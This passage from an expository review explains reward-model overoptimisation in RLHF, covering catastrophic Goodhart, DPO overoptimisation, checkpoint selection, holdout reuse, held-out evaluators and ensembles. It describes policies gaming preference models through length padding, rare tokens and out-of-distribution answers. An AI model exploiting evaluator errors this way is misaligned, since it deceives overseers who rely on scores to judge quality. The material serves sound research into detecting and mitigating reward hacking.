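They attribute most of the actual fall in quality to extremal effects, which appear when optimisation leads the policy to produce answers outside the range the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, for example, the proxy would score a very long answer highly even though the extra length no longer helped. Gao and colleagues had seen optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. Lambert's textbook chapter *Over Optimization* gives a cruder example, in which a policy repeats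 rare tokens that raise the score because of quirks in the preference model's training.

In the adversarial case, the policy actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and they warned that their formulas may not hold for systems that can.

### When a few errors are enormous

The regressional formula relies on extreme errors being rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

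They proved that a KL penalty then gives no protection. Suppose the starting policy's chance of producing an answer that scores above t is 1/t³, so one answer in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that produces such answers one time in a thousand raises its average score by about 1 or more, with a KL divergence from the starting policy of only about 0.013 nats. Producing answers that score above a million, one time in a million, brings at least the same gain with a divergence of about 0.00003 nats. Rarer, higher-scoring answers can keep the gain at this level while reducing the divergence further.

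This policy writes ordinary answers 999 times in 1,000 and an extremely overrated one once. Its average score can be arbitrarily high while its average quality stays where it started. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. If the chance of a score above t were e^(−t) instead, the step to scores above 1,000 would require a KL divergence of about 0.99 nats, and moving to still higher scores would not reduce it.

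Errors with light tails are much less dangerous if they are also independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues proved that loosening the KL penalty then raises true quality without limit, provided that quality has no upper bound. They found a similar difference between heavy and light tails when they modelled optimisation as keeping only answers above a score threshold, so the problem with heavy tails is not limited to KL penalties.

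To find out which case applies in practice, they examined two openly available preference models. One, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normal scores to 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, which suggests light tails. Its scores on 30,000 strings of random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token strings that would score unusually high. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have raised the KL divergence by about 13 nats and the average score by less than 0.03. They could not search every string, so a stronger search might still find extreme scores.

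Light tails are hard to reconcile with the drop in gold score that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality, so whatever earns an answer an undeserved high score also tends to make it worse.

Selecting for higher scores can lower real quality even when scoring errors are unbiased, if the size of the errors depends on quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Answers within one standard deviation of the average receive errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers are scored exactly. Calculating from these assumptions gives an average quality of about 0.70 for answers that score above 1.5, but only 0.34 for those that score above 3. Most answers that score above 3 are near-average ones with large positive errors.

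A bounded score would rule out the catastrophic case, but Kwa and colleagues point out that it would also remove the incentive to pursue very large real gains.

### Larger preference models, more data and the KL penalty

For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for proxies of every size, while β fell steadily with the logarithm of size. A larger proxy therefore adds little gain early on but delays the decline in real quality. In the best-of-n illustration, halving β to 0.1 would double the peak gain to 2.5 and quadruple the KL divergence at which the peak occurs.

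More comparisons also raised the gold score and narrowed its gap to the proxy score, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data barely helped. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a test loss of 0.686, where guessing gives 0.693. Four passes over them gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. The gold score after optimisation followed the same pattern.

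In Stiennon and colleagues' human data, doubling the number of comparisons raised the preference model's accuracy by about 1.1%, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%.

Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes and saw no sign that the larger policy found the proxy's errors faster. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

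Gao and colleagues trained policies with various KL penalties and concluded that the penalty acts much like early stopping. The gold score depended only on how far each policy had moved from its starting point. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score and so widened the gap between the two scores, so they set the penalty to zero in their other experiments.

Lambert disagrees and says that a stronger penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL distance. The disagreement may be due to differences in training settings. PPO also limits how much the policy changes in each update, and this appeared to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, though Gao and colleagues could not explain why.

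In either case, the developer still has to choose how far the policy should go. The proxy score doesn't show whether a penalty is so weak that the policy passes the peak in real quality, or so strong that it gives up real gains. To find out, the developer needs another source of judgement, such as people comparing the trained policy's answers.

### Methods without a separate preference model

DPO, which Frick and colleagues used on pairs chosen by preference models, can also learn directly from human comparisons. The policy's own probabilities then take the place of a separate preference model, with an implicit score for each answer of

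r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Training applies the usual preference-model loss to this score, so the answer people preferred should become more likely, relative to the starting policy, than the one they rejected. The parameter β controls how far the policy may move from its starting point, much like a penalty coefficient.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that overoptimisation also occurs with direct alignment algorithms, even though there is no outside score to exploit. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation data, using DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with those in the dataset, and its verdicts served as the gold score.

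Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved further from their starting point. Policies that were allowed to move further often did best after a quarter of a pass through the data and got worse after that. The smallest model moved furthest and began to overoptimise almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO.

This effect of size does not contradict Gao and colleagues' finding about policies, because a larger model trained with DPO is also a larger implicit preference model.

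Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n formula, fitted them about equally well. The results therefore support a rise followed by a fall but do not favour either formula.

Rafailov and colleagues also tried correcting for length, because DPO is known to encourage long answers. The correction changed the trade-off between win rate and KL but did not stop overoptimisation, and may have made it worse. Among models of the same size, they also found no discernible relationship between the implicit score's accuracy on human comparisons and the quality of the policy.

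They attribute the problem to answers the training data doesn't cover. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contains two comparisons, one ranking A above B and the other B above A. Training should make A and B equally likely, but the data doesn't determine how likely C should be. A policy that splits its answers evenly between A and B has the same loss as one that nearly always answers C, which nobody judged. In a small artificial task with a single comparison, all three methods shifted substantial probability to sequences absent from the data.

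### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for how the amount of comparison data affects the result. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, by Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias of MIT, proposes one. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

In a simple model, the gold scores of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of n draws is on average about σ√(2 log n) above the mean. Best-of-n sampling uses about log n nats of KL divergence, so the average gain in gold score at K nats is at most about σ√(2K).

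The data sets a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and only some fraction p of these will be relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons reveal nothing about any other answer, so the gain cannot exceed what the best of about 2pM draws would bring. Together these limits give

gain ≤ σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The researchers also proved that a well-chosen set of comparisons can come within a constant factor of this limit, even when the labels are noisy.

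The advice is to let the budget K grow with log(pM). A smaller budget gives up some of the gain the data could support, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. Ten times as many comparisons would justify raising K by only about 2.3 nats. In the pure form of the law, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the attainable gain by only about 40%.

To test the effect of M, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A separate assistant model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena users, and the gold model labelled the resulting 300 pairs per prompt. The researchers varied M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. They then used each proxy to select among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold score each proxy reached.

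For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, √log M fitted the peak gains with an R² of 0.992 (1 would be a perfect fit), compared with 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. For the larger proxies with noise-free labels, the R² for √log M was 0.970 to 0.989. When random noise changed about a third of the labels, it was still 0.947 to 0.963.

These results are good evidence that the benefit of more data grows very slowly, but weaker evidence for the square root. Plain log M fitted the smallest proxy almost as well as the square root did (0.990), and slightly better when the labels were noisy. Each fit is based on ten trained proxies.

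The advice about K has less direct support. Selecting from 8,192 answers uses only about 8 nats, while log M at 300,000 comparisons is 12.6. Unless p is small, the recommended budget for the largest datasets is larger than any the researchers tested. Developers also can't look up p, which the researchers describe as a stylised measure of how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another.

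### What a synthetic gold score leaves untested

A gold model lets researchers measure the gap between the proxy and the labels it learned from, but not the gap between those labels and what people actually want. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work, and mention labellers who choose an answer that only appears to meet their intent. A gold model inherits such mistakes, so its score may keep rising while the answers get less accurate.

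Gao and colleagues also warn that preference models may make correlated errors. Their proxies and gold model were all built on GPT-3, and if both overrate the same kind of answer, that shared error looks like real improvement in the results. Both limitations suggest that the gold curve could look better than a curve based on human judgements. The 2026 experiment used different model families for the gold model and the proxies, which may reduce shared errors, but it also had no human judgements of the optimised answers.

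The MIT researchers also trained no policies. Besides using best-of-n, they simulated reinforcement learning by giving more weight to high-scoring answers from the same fixed pool. A policy in training can learn to give answers that its starting version would almost never have written, which such a pool would not contain. The researchers list human preferences and actual policy training as the next things to test.

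## Choosing between candidate models by their score

A training project produces many candidate models, including checkpoints (copies saved at intervals during a run) and models from separate runs with different settings or mixes of training data. The developer has to choose one to release, and a preference model can score thousands of answers from each candidate far more cheaply than people can compare them. Choosing the highest scorer creates a weaker form of the loop between measuring and training, because the score affects which model is released without necessarily being used to train any of them.

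### Choices made by score in practice

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI chose the final imitation-trained models for InstructGPT by preference model score, because they found that it predicted human preferences better than validation loss did. They tried seven learning rates at each of the two smaller model sizes and five at the largest. Validation loss, the usual criterion for choosing between such runs, measures how well a model predicts human-written answers kept out of training. It got worse after one pass through the data, but they trained for 16 passes because longer training raised both the preference model's score and human ratings.

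OpenAI used the preference model's score to choose checkpoints for two rival models, which were versions of GPT-3 it had trained on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples from each. The FLAN version's score levelled off after about 400,000 examples, and the checkpoint with the highest score had seen 896,000. Choosing a poor checkpoint could have made a rival weaker than necessary. But people made the final comparisons, on prompts from customers whose data OpenAI had not used in training, so the preference model's score was not part of the reported win rates.

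Recent research also selects reinforcement learning checkpoints by their reward. *PragReST* (2026), which trains models to understand implied meaning, uses a judge model's verdicts on correctness as the reward. It then keeps the checkpoint that the same judge scores highest on newly generated questions, after removing any that appeared in training. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) scores each checkpoint using examples from the training steps just before it, so it needs no separate set of questions. The score is the average reward on the examples the model was least certain about, for instance the most uncertain 3%.

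Selecting by reward is riskier here than it was for InstructGPT's imitation-trained models, because these candidates were already trained on the reward. If the reward is a preference model's score, the highest-scoring checkpoint may be one of the most overoptimised. *PragReST* guards against part of this risk by testing the chosen checkpoint on separate benchmarks.

### How luck inflates the winner's score

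Suppose a developer has twenty candidates, all exactly as good as the current model, and compares each one with the current model on 1,000 independent prompts. Every true win rate is 50%, and the standard error of each measurement is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points. On average, the highest of the twenty measured win rates is 1.87 standard errors above 50%, or about 53%, so the top-scoring candidate looks 3 points better than it is. There is a 64% chance that at least one of the twenty passes a one-sided significance test at the 5% level.

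A simple bound covers any number of candidates. Let Z₁ to Zₖ be the measurement errors, each normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. For any positive t,

exp(t · E[max Z]) ≤ E[exp(t · max Z)] ≤ k · exp(t²σ²/2)

The second step holds because the largest of k positive numbers can't exceed their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[max Z] ≤ (ln k)/t + tσ²/2, which is smallest at t = √(2 ln k)/σ. The result is

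E[max Z] ≤ σ√(2 ln k)

With 1,000 comparisons per candidate, the average inflation and the bound are as follows.

| Equally good candidates | Average inflation (points) | Bound (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.1 | 5.9 |

The inflation in the winner's score grows slowly with the number of candidates, and four times as many comparisons would halve it. The bound does not require the errors to be independent. If all the candidates answer the same prompts, an unusually easy set raises every score together and gives no candidate an advantage, so the winner's inflation is smaller. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) argues that reusing a test set does less harm when the models are similar, which should be the case for checkpoints from a single run.

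Real candidates usually differ in quality, and then the winner's lead is partly real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the average overstatement, apart from any error common to all the candidates, as

(1 − h²) × s × κ

Here s is the standard deviation of the measured scores, κ is the average maximum of k standard normal draws (1.87 when k is 20), and h² is the share of the variation in measured scores that comes from real differences. If the candidates' true win rates also have a standard deviation of 1.6 points, h² is one half and s is about 2.2. On average, the highest-scoring of twenty candidates will then score about 4.2 points above the average candidate but really be about 2.1 points better, so choosing by score is worthwhile even though the measured gain is twice the real one.

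Accepting any apparent improvement can mislead even when there is only one candidate. Suppose a change lowers the true win rate by 1.6 points, and the standard error is also 1.6 points. The measurement will show an improvement about 16% of the time. In those cases, it overstates the change by an average of 1.53 standard errors, or 2.4 points, according to the paper's formula, so the harmful change appears to be a gain of about 0.8 points on average.

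### Errors that fresh prompts do not remove

Measuring the winner again on new prompts removes the inflation due to sampling, because the new errors did not affect the developer's choice. In the first example, the win rate would fall to 50% on average. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) fixes each choice of checkpoint before evaluating it on independent test items. When new test items are scarce, *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) proposes estimating the inflation by repeatedly resampling the existing items and ranking the models again.

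The evaluator's own errors are different. If a preference model overrates long answers, it will overrate the candidate that writes them on every new set of prompts. A candidate's measured score has three parts:

measured score = true quality + evaluator's bias + sampling error

New prompts change only the sampling error in the scores. Suppose the developer scores 100,000 answers per candidate, which reduces the standard error to 0.16 points. Among twenty equally good candidates, sampling error then inflates the winner's score by an average of only 0.3 points. But if the evaluator's bias varies between the candidates with a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner still looks about 3.7 points better than it is. Another 100,000 prompts would confirm its lead because the evaluator would have the same biases.

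The distinction between sampling error and bias matters particularly for preference models because their scores cost so little to produce. A developer can collect enough scores to make the sampling error negligible and report a very narrow confidence interval, but the interval does not measure bias. Detecting the bias requires a different evaluator that does not share it.

### Keeping a reused test honest

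The bound σ√(2 ln k) assumes that the candidates were fixed before the test. Developers usually look at the results before designing the next candidate, so information about the particular test items gets into the models.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how a competitor in a machine learning competition can inflate a score by using feedback from repeated submissions. The competitor guesses a list of hidden yes-or-no labels and sees a score after each attempt. The competitor submits k random lists, keeps those that scored at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each label. The vote's score on the n hidden labels rises above 50% by an amount proportional to √(k/n), though the competitor has learned nothing that would help on other labels. By a rough calculation, combining the feedback from 1,000 random lists on 4,000 labels gives a score of about 61%, while picking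 the best single list gives about 52.6%.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, offer a defence called the reusable holdout. The developer can examine one dataset freely but can reach a second, the holdout, only through an algorithm. For each candidate, their algorithm, Thresholdout, compares the average result on the two datasets:

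- If the averages differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the average from the open dataset. The developer learns only that the holdout roughly agrees.
- If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average with random noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. Once the budget is gone, it stops answering.

The algorithm therefore reveals little about the holdout unless a candidate has overfitted the open data. Dwork and colleagues proved that the number of questions the algorithm can answer accurately grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of overfitted candidates grows more slowly than the square of that size.

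The researchers tested Thresholdout on 10,000 meaningless attributes and random labels, where no classifier can truly exceed 50% accuracy. An analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in the training and holdout data, then built a classifier that took a vote of the 500 most strongly correlated. An ordinary holdout of 10,000 examples made this classifier appear over 63% accurate, whereas the accuracy reported by Thresholdout stayed close to the true value. When 20 of the attributes carried information, the analyst could still find a good classifier using Thresholdout. The researchers used weaker settings than their proof requires, so the experiment supports the method but does not test the guarantee.

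Blum and Hardt propose a simpler remedy, the Ladder. The leaderboard publishes a competitor's new score only if it beats their previous best by a set margin. It rounds the published score to a multiple of that margin, and otherwise repeats the old best. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the margin is 0.01, a competitor can see at most about 100 improvements, however many attempts they make. Few sequences of feedback are therefore possible, which gives the competitor little to exploit.

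For k submissions and n test items, the Ladder's error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). Blum and Hardt also proved that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k / n), even if all the candidates are fixed in advance. This lower bound has the same form as σ√(2 ln k), since σ is proportional to 1/√n.

The margin is hard to choose beforehand, so another version of the method sets it automatically. It compares the new candidate with the previous best on each test item and requires an improvement larger than one standard error of the difference. On 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest, it produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's ordinary leaderboard. The protection weakens if one competitor uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The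 same concern would apply to teams in one company that keep separate records on a shared test.

A developer who selects models by preference score can often draw new prompts instead of using these methods. The methods are more useful for tests that are expensive to replace, such as questions with expert-checked answers. Neither method corrects a biased evaluator, because both only keep the score on the test sample close to the evaluator's average score over all possible items.

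### Why reused tests have often held up

Researchers have reused some test sets for years with less harm than theory says is possible. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets of two image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Models' accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet one.

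Later models tended to lose less accuracy on the new images than earlier ones. If overfitting to the old tests had caused the drop, later models should have lost more, because they had more opportunity to benefit from tuning on the old images. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Each point gained on the original test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test, and the order of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder. The old scores were therefore a poor measure of absolute accuracy on new images, but they still showed which model was better, which is what a developer needs when choosing between candidates.

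*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) extended the question to 120 Kaggle competitions, on subjects including speech recognition and insurance purchases. Competitors saw their scores on a public part of the test data during the contest, and Kaggle used a hidden part to decide the final ranking. The two sets of scores agreed closely. Even among the best submissions, any overfitting typically amounted to less than one point of accuracy. The exceptions included a contest with only 90 public test items and another whose data came from just seven people. Some gaps, especially among top submissions, were too large to be chance under an idealised model, which suggests that there was some overfitting, though the effects were small. Similarly, *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found that tuning settings caused no overfitting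 in about 60% of the runs it examined.

Blum and Hardt suggest one reason for this. If people use a test only to check whether their latest model clearly beats the previous best, they are in effect running the Ladder by hand.

These results are reassuring about choosing among a moderate number of candidates on a large test set, but they are much less informative about training on an evaluator. The Kaggle study measured whether scores carried over to new items. Its public and hidden data had the same kind of labels, so a fault in the labelling would have affected both and gone unnoticed. A preference model's inflated scores can also carry over to new items, so the same test could miss them.

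An image classifier also has to choose from a fixed list of labels, and it scores on an image only by giving the label the test counts as correct. A policy can write any text, so it can drift into unfamiliar answers that the preference model overrates. Such answers caused the gold scores to fall in the overoptimisation experiments, and no number of fresh prompts would have prevented this.

Training also uses far more information from the evaluator than choosing between candidates does. Recording which of twenty candidates scored highest takes about 4.3 bits, whereas OpenAI's reinforcement learning for InstructGPT used scores for 256,000 answers and updated the policy after each batch of 512.

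## Checking the trained assistant with a second preference model or with people

A different evaluator might reveal a preference model's biases, which new prompts alone cannot do. The cheapest option is a held-out preference model, which is trained on separate comparisons and is not used to train or select the policy it evaluates.

### Anthropic's split experiment

Bai and colleagues split about 140,000 of Anthropic's comparisons in half and trained separate preference models on each half. They then trained policies to raise the score from one half's preference model, and used held-out models from the other half to score the same policies throughout training. Both scores should rise together if training improves the answers, but the held-out score should lag if the policies exploit errors peculiar to one preference model.

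The preference models and the policies came in the same seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one set of runs, all seven policies trained against the largest preference model; in the other, each policy trained against one of its own size. Held-out preference models of every size scored every policy, which gave 49 evaluations per set. Each preference model's zero point is arbitrary, so the researchers first subtracted the model's average score on several thousand separate samples.

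In every run, the two scores agreed closely at first, but the held-out score was later the lower of the two. With 52-billion-parameter preference models, they agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. Bai and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that the policy had overoptimised against the first preference model, which had become overconfident about the policy's answers. The gap alone doesn't show that the answers were getting worse, because the held-out score can still be rising, only more slowly than the other score.

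Larger preference models were more robust, both as training objectives and as evaluators. Policies trained against small ones eventually scored poorly on the largest held-out model, and larger held-out models separated strong policies from weak ones more clearly. The results for small policies are less reliable because their training was unstable and some runs ended early. Nearly all the comparisons also involved answers from 52-billion-parameter language models, so the answers of small policies were unlike those the preference models were trained on.

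The researchers limited answers in this experiment to 32 tokens, or roughly 25 words. That left the policies almost no room for padding, so the experiment could hardly have detected a bias towards length, one of the most common faults in preference models.

Splitting the data lowers a preference model's accuracy only slightly. Halving the number of comparisons reduces it by about one percentage point, according to the formula that Bai and colleagues fitted to their helpfulness data.

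This kind of test can work even when both preference models are trained on the same data. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained several preference models on the same comparisons and found that a policy's gains on one did not carry over to another. The comparisons don't determine how to score unfamiliar answers, so two preference models can fit them equally well and still disagree about a trained policy's answers.

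### Errors that both preference models share

Bai and colleagues warn that their split experiment is not conclusive, because the two preference models may fail in the same way. Each score has three parts:

score = quality + shared error + own error

The held-out model can reveal only the error that the first model doesn't share with it. Suppose that quality has a variance of 1, that the shared error and each model's own error each have a variance of 0.5, and that all are independent and normally distributed. Answers that score 4 on the preference model used in training will then score 3 on average on the held-out one, but their average quality will be only 2. The training model's score overstates quality by two points, and comparing the two scores reveals only one of those points.

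The two halves of Anthropic's preference data had a lot in common, including the crowdworkers who made the choices. An earlier problem in the project shows how a flaw in such data can affect both halves. Many policies gave the same exaggerated answer to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the harmlessness data, in which workers had picked the more harmful of two replies, so the data showed what to avoid but contained few good replies to difficult requests. Both halves would have this gap, so a held-out model would probably have scored the therapy advice highly too.

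The researchers did find a sign of the fault with a different check, which compared the policy's scores with those of the answers in the comparison data. The policy's helpfulness scores were within the usual range, but its harmlessness scores were in the upper tail, where the preference model had few examples to learn from.

### Crowdworkers' choices against the predicted score

Bai and colleagues regard human comparison as the rigorous way to test whether a preference model's score is still accurate. They saved copies of a policy at several points in its training and had crowdworkers chat with two of them. At each turn, both copies replied and the worker picked one of the replies. The researchers converted the wins and losses to Elo ratings and compared these with the ratings that the preference model's scores implied.

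The workers' choices showed that the policies had improved considerably, but by much less than the preference model had predicted. Suppose, for example, that a trained policy scores two points above its starting version. The preference model then predicts an 88% win rate, or a lead of about 347 Elo points. If workers choose the trained policy's replies only 70% of the time, its actual lead is 400 × log₁₀(0.7/0.3), or 147 Elo points, which is less than half the predicted lead.

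Part of such a gap can come from a difference in the conversations. The preference model's prediction used prompts in which other models had written the earlier turns, and the policy added only one reply. In the crowdworkers' chats, the two copies being compared wrote all the assistant's turns. Bai and colleagues call this a distributional shift.

The gap may also arise because preferences don't add up along a single scale. If policy A beats B by two points and B beats C by two points, the scale implies that A beats C by four points and wins 98% of the time. People may choose A over C less often than that, even if the predictions for A against B and B against C are both correct. The remaining explanation is that the preference model wrongly favours the trained policy's answers.

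To separate these causes, the researchers had the preference model score the crowdworkers' own conversations. The predicted lead shrank, and they attribute "a significant proportion" of the original gap to the change in conversations. They then recalculated the ratings using only which reply in each pair the preference model scored higher. This made no significant difference, so most of the remaining gap came from cases where the preference model and the workers favoured different replies.

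A gap between predicted and observed win rates therefore doesn't directly measure overoptimisation. But the shift still matters to a developer who wants to know how an assistant will do in real conversations, because users will also talk to it over many turns. Whatever caused the gap, the score on prepared prompts was a poor guide to how the assistant did in long conversations.

Human judgements agreed with the preference model when optimisation was lighter. Bai and colleagues used a preference model to pick the best of 4, 16 or 64 replies from an unchanged language model, and crowdworkers clearly preferred replies picked from larger sets.

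All these checks show whether the preference model predicts crowdworkers' choices, not whether those choices are sound. Workers from the same pool also supplied the training comparisons, so if they like a confident falsehood, the predicted and observed ratings can agree perfectly.

### Llama 2's second preference model

Meta reported a more reassuring result in *Llama 2* (2023), its paper on a family of openly released language models. It trained one preference model for helpfulness and another for safety, and used them to train five successive versions of the chat assistant. To choose between candidates for each version, Meta first used scores from its latest preference models. It later had people evaluate the major versions.

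Meta cited Goodhart's law as a reason to also score the assistant with a more general preference model, trained on a variety of public comparison datasets. It saw no divergence between this model and its own preference models, and suggested that regularly updating its own models might have helped to prevent divergence.

The general model's scores could have revealed that a policy was exploiting quirks of Meta's own annotators or guidelines. They were less likely to reveal errors common in public comparison data, because Meta's preference models had also been trained partly on public datasets. If both kinds of data favoured long or agreeable answers, a policy that produced more of them would have scored higher on both Meta's models and the general model.

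The check may also have been too weak to detect much divergence. On pairs from Meta's helpfulness test set, two publicly available preference models picked the preferred answer only 53% and 54% of the time, compared with 63% for Meta's helpfulness model. If the general model was no more accurate than these two, its scores would have changed only slightly as answer quality changed on such prompts. Meta gives no scores or accuracy figures with its finding, so it is hard to know how large a divergence the check could have missed.

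Meta's comparisons of Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT gave different results depending on the evaluator. Meta's own preference models scored Llama 2-Chat higher on both helpfulness and safety from the third version trained with human feedback onward. Its lead was smaller when GPT-4 was the judge, though the final version still won more than 60% of comparisons. Human raters also compared the largest Llama 2-Chat model with ChatGPT for helpfulness, as part of an evaluation on about 4,000 prompts. Llama 2-Chat won 36% of these comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%, which is a 53% win rate excluding ties.

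The prompts differed, so the evaluators don't explain the whole difference. Still, one would expect this pattern if training had inflated the score. Llama 2-Chat had been trained to score well on Meta's preference models and ChatGPT had not, so any inflation would have raised only Llama 2-Chat's score. Meta acknowledged that its preference models might favour its own assistant.

People reading the answers also found that the third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming poems, even though the assistant had kept improving overall. The average score had not revealed this. Few prompts ask for rhymes, so a large loss on them can have little effect on an average over all prompts. Developers would have the same difficulty with a second preference model if they looked only at its average.

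### Training on several preference models at once

A developer with several preference models can also combine them into an ensemble and use it as the training objective. The hope is that an answer exploiting an error in one model will not get a high score from the others.

The simplest way to combine the scores is to average them. A more cautious approach is to take the lowest score, or to subtract from the average a penalty that grows with the disagreement between the models. The table shows invented scores from three preference models, with a penalty of half the variance.

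| Answer | Three scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Poor answer that one model overrates | 1.0, 1.2, 4.0 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Poor answer that all three overrate | 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

Both cautious rules reject the answer that only one model overrates, but averaging the scores ranks it above the good answer. None of the rules rejects the answer that all three models overrate.

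Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested these rules by scoring the results with a gold preference model. Ensembles almost always did better than a single preference model. In best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 answers, neither cautious rule led to any overoptimisation, but averaging did when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty eliminated it. At every penalty tested, the cautious rules led to final gold scores at least as high as those from a single preference model.

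The main drawback is that the developer has to train and run several models, which takes more compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports a version that needs less, in which three small scoring layers share one large model. With a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, PPO against a single preference model made the gold score rise and then fall, as is typical. The shared version prevented much of the fall and reached about the same gold score as three separate models.

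Weight averaging merges the ensemble into one model. The developer trains several preference models under different conditions and averages their parameters, so scoring an answer takes no more computation than with a single model. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues proposed this in *WARM* (2024). According to *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on a related way of merging preference models, averaging parameters makes scores more reliable on answers unlike the training data. But the merged model gives only one score, so the developer can no longer see where the original models disagreed.

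The measured benefits of ensembles depend on how different the members are. Eisenstein and colleagues tested two kinds of ensemble. In one, the members differed only in the random seed for their final training on preference comparisons. In the other, each member had been pretrained separately. The separately pretrained ensembles generalised better, and both kinds outperformed single preference models. Policies could still exploit some faults, because every member made similar errors. Coste and colleagues could have missed such faults if their gold model shared them.

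Training on an ensemble also leaves fewer preference models for checking the assistant. Once a model contributes to the training score, it is no longer held out, and agreement between members partly reflects that the policy has learned to score well with all of them. A developer with five preference models may do better to train on four and keep the fifth for measurement.

### How many independent evaluators an ensemble contains

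Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculated how much averaging can help when evaluators share errors. Suppose there are J evaluators, the errors of each have variance σ², and the average correlation between two evaluators' errors is ρ. The error of their average score then has variance

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

With uncorrelated errors, four evaluators reduce the variance to a quarter. With correlated errors, the variance never falls below ρσ², however many evaluators there are. Dividing σ² by the variance gives the number of independent evaluators that would do equally well:

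effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Afrin and Shihab tested real preference models and found that four were worth about 1.5 independent ones. That corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1.8 independent ones.

The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the researchers measured errors against the scores of another preference model. When that model is wrong about an answer, all the evaluators appear to make the same error, so they look more alike than they are.

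Shared errors matter most when a policy or a selection procedure searches for high scores. Suppose the errors are normally distributed with mean zero and the ensemble picks the highest-scoring of K answers. Its average score then overstates the winner's quality by at most √(2v ln K) in expectation, where v is the variance in the first formula, though the overstatement in a single selection can be larger. The same bound applies to choosing between candidate models. With σ = 1 and K = 32, the bound is 2.6 for one evaluator, 2.1 for four with the measured correlation, and 2.0 for an unlimited number.

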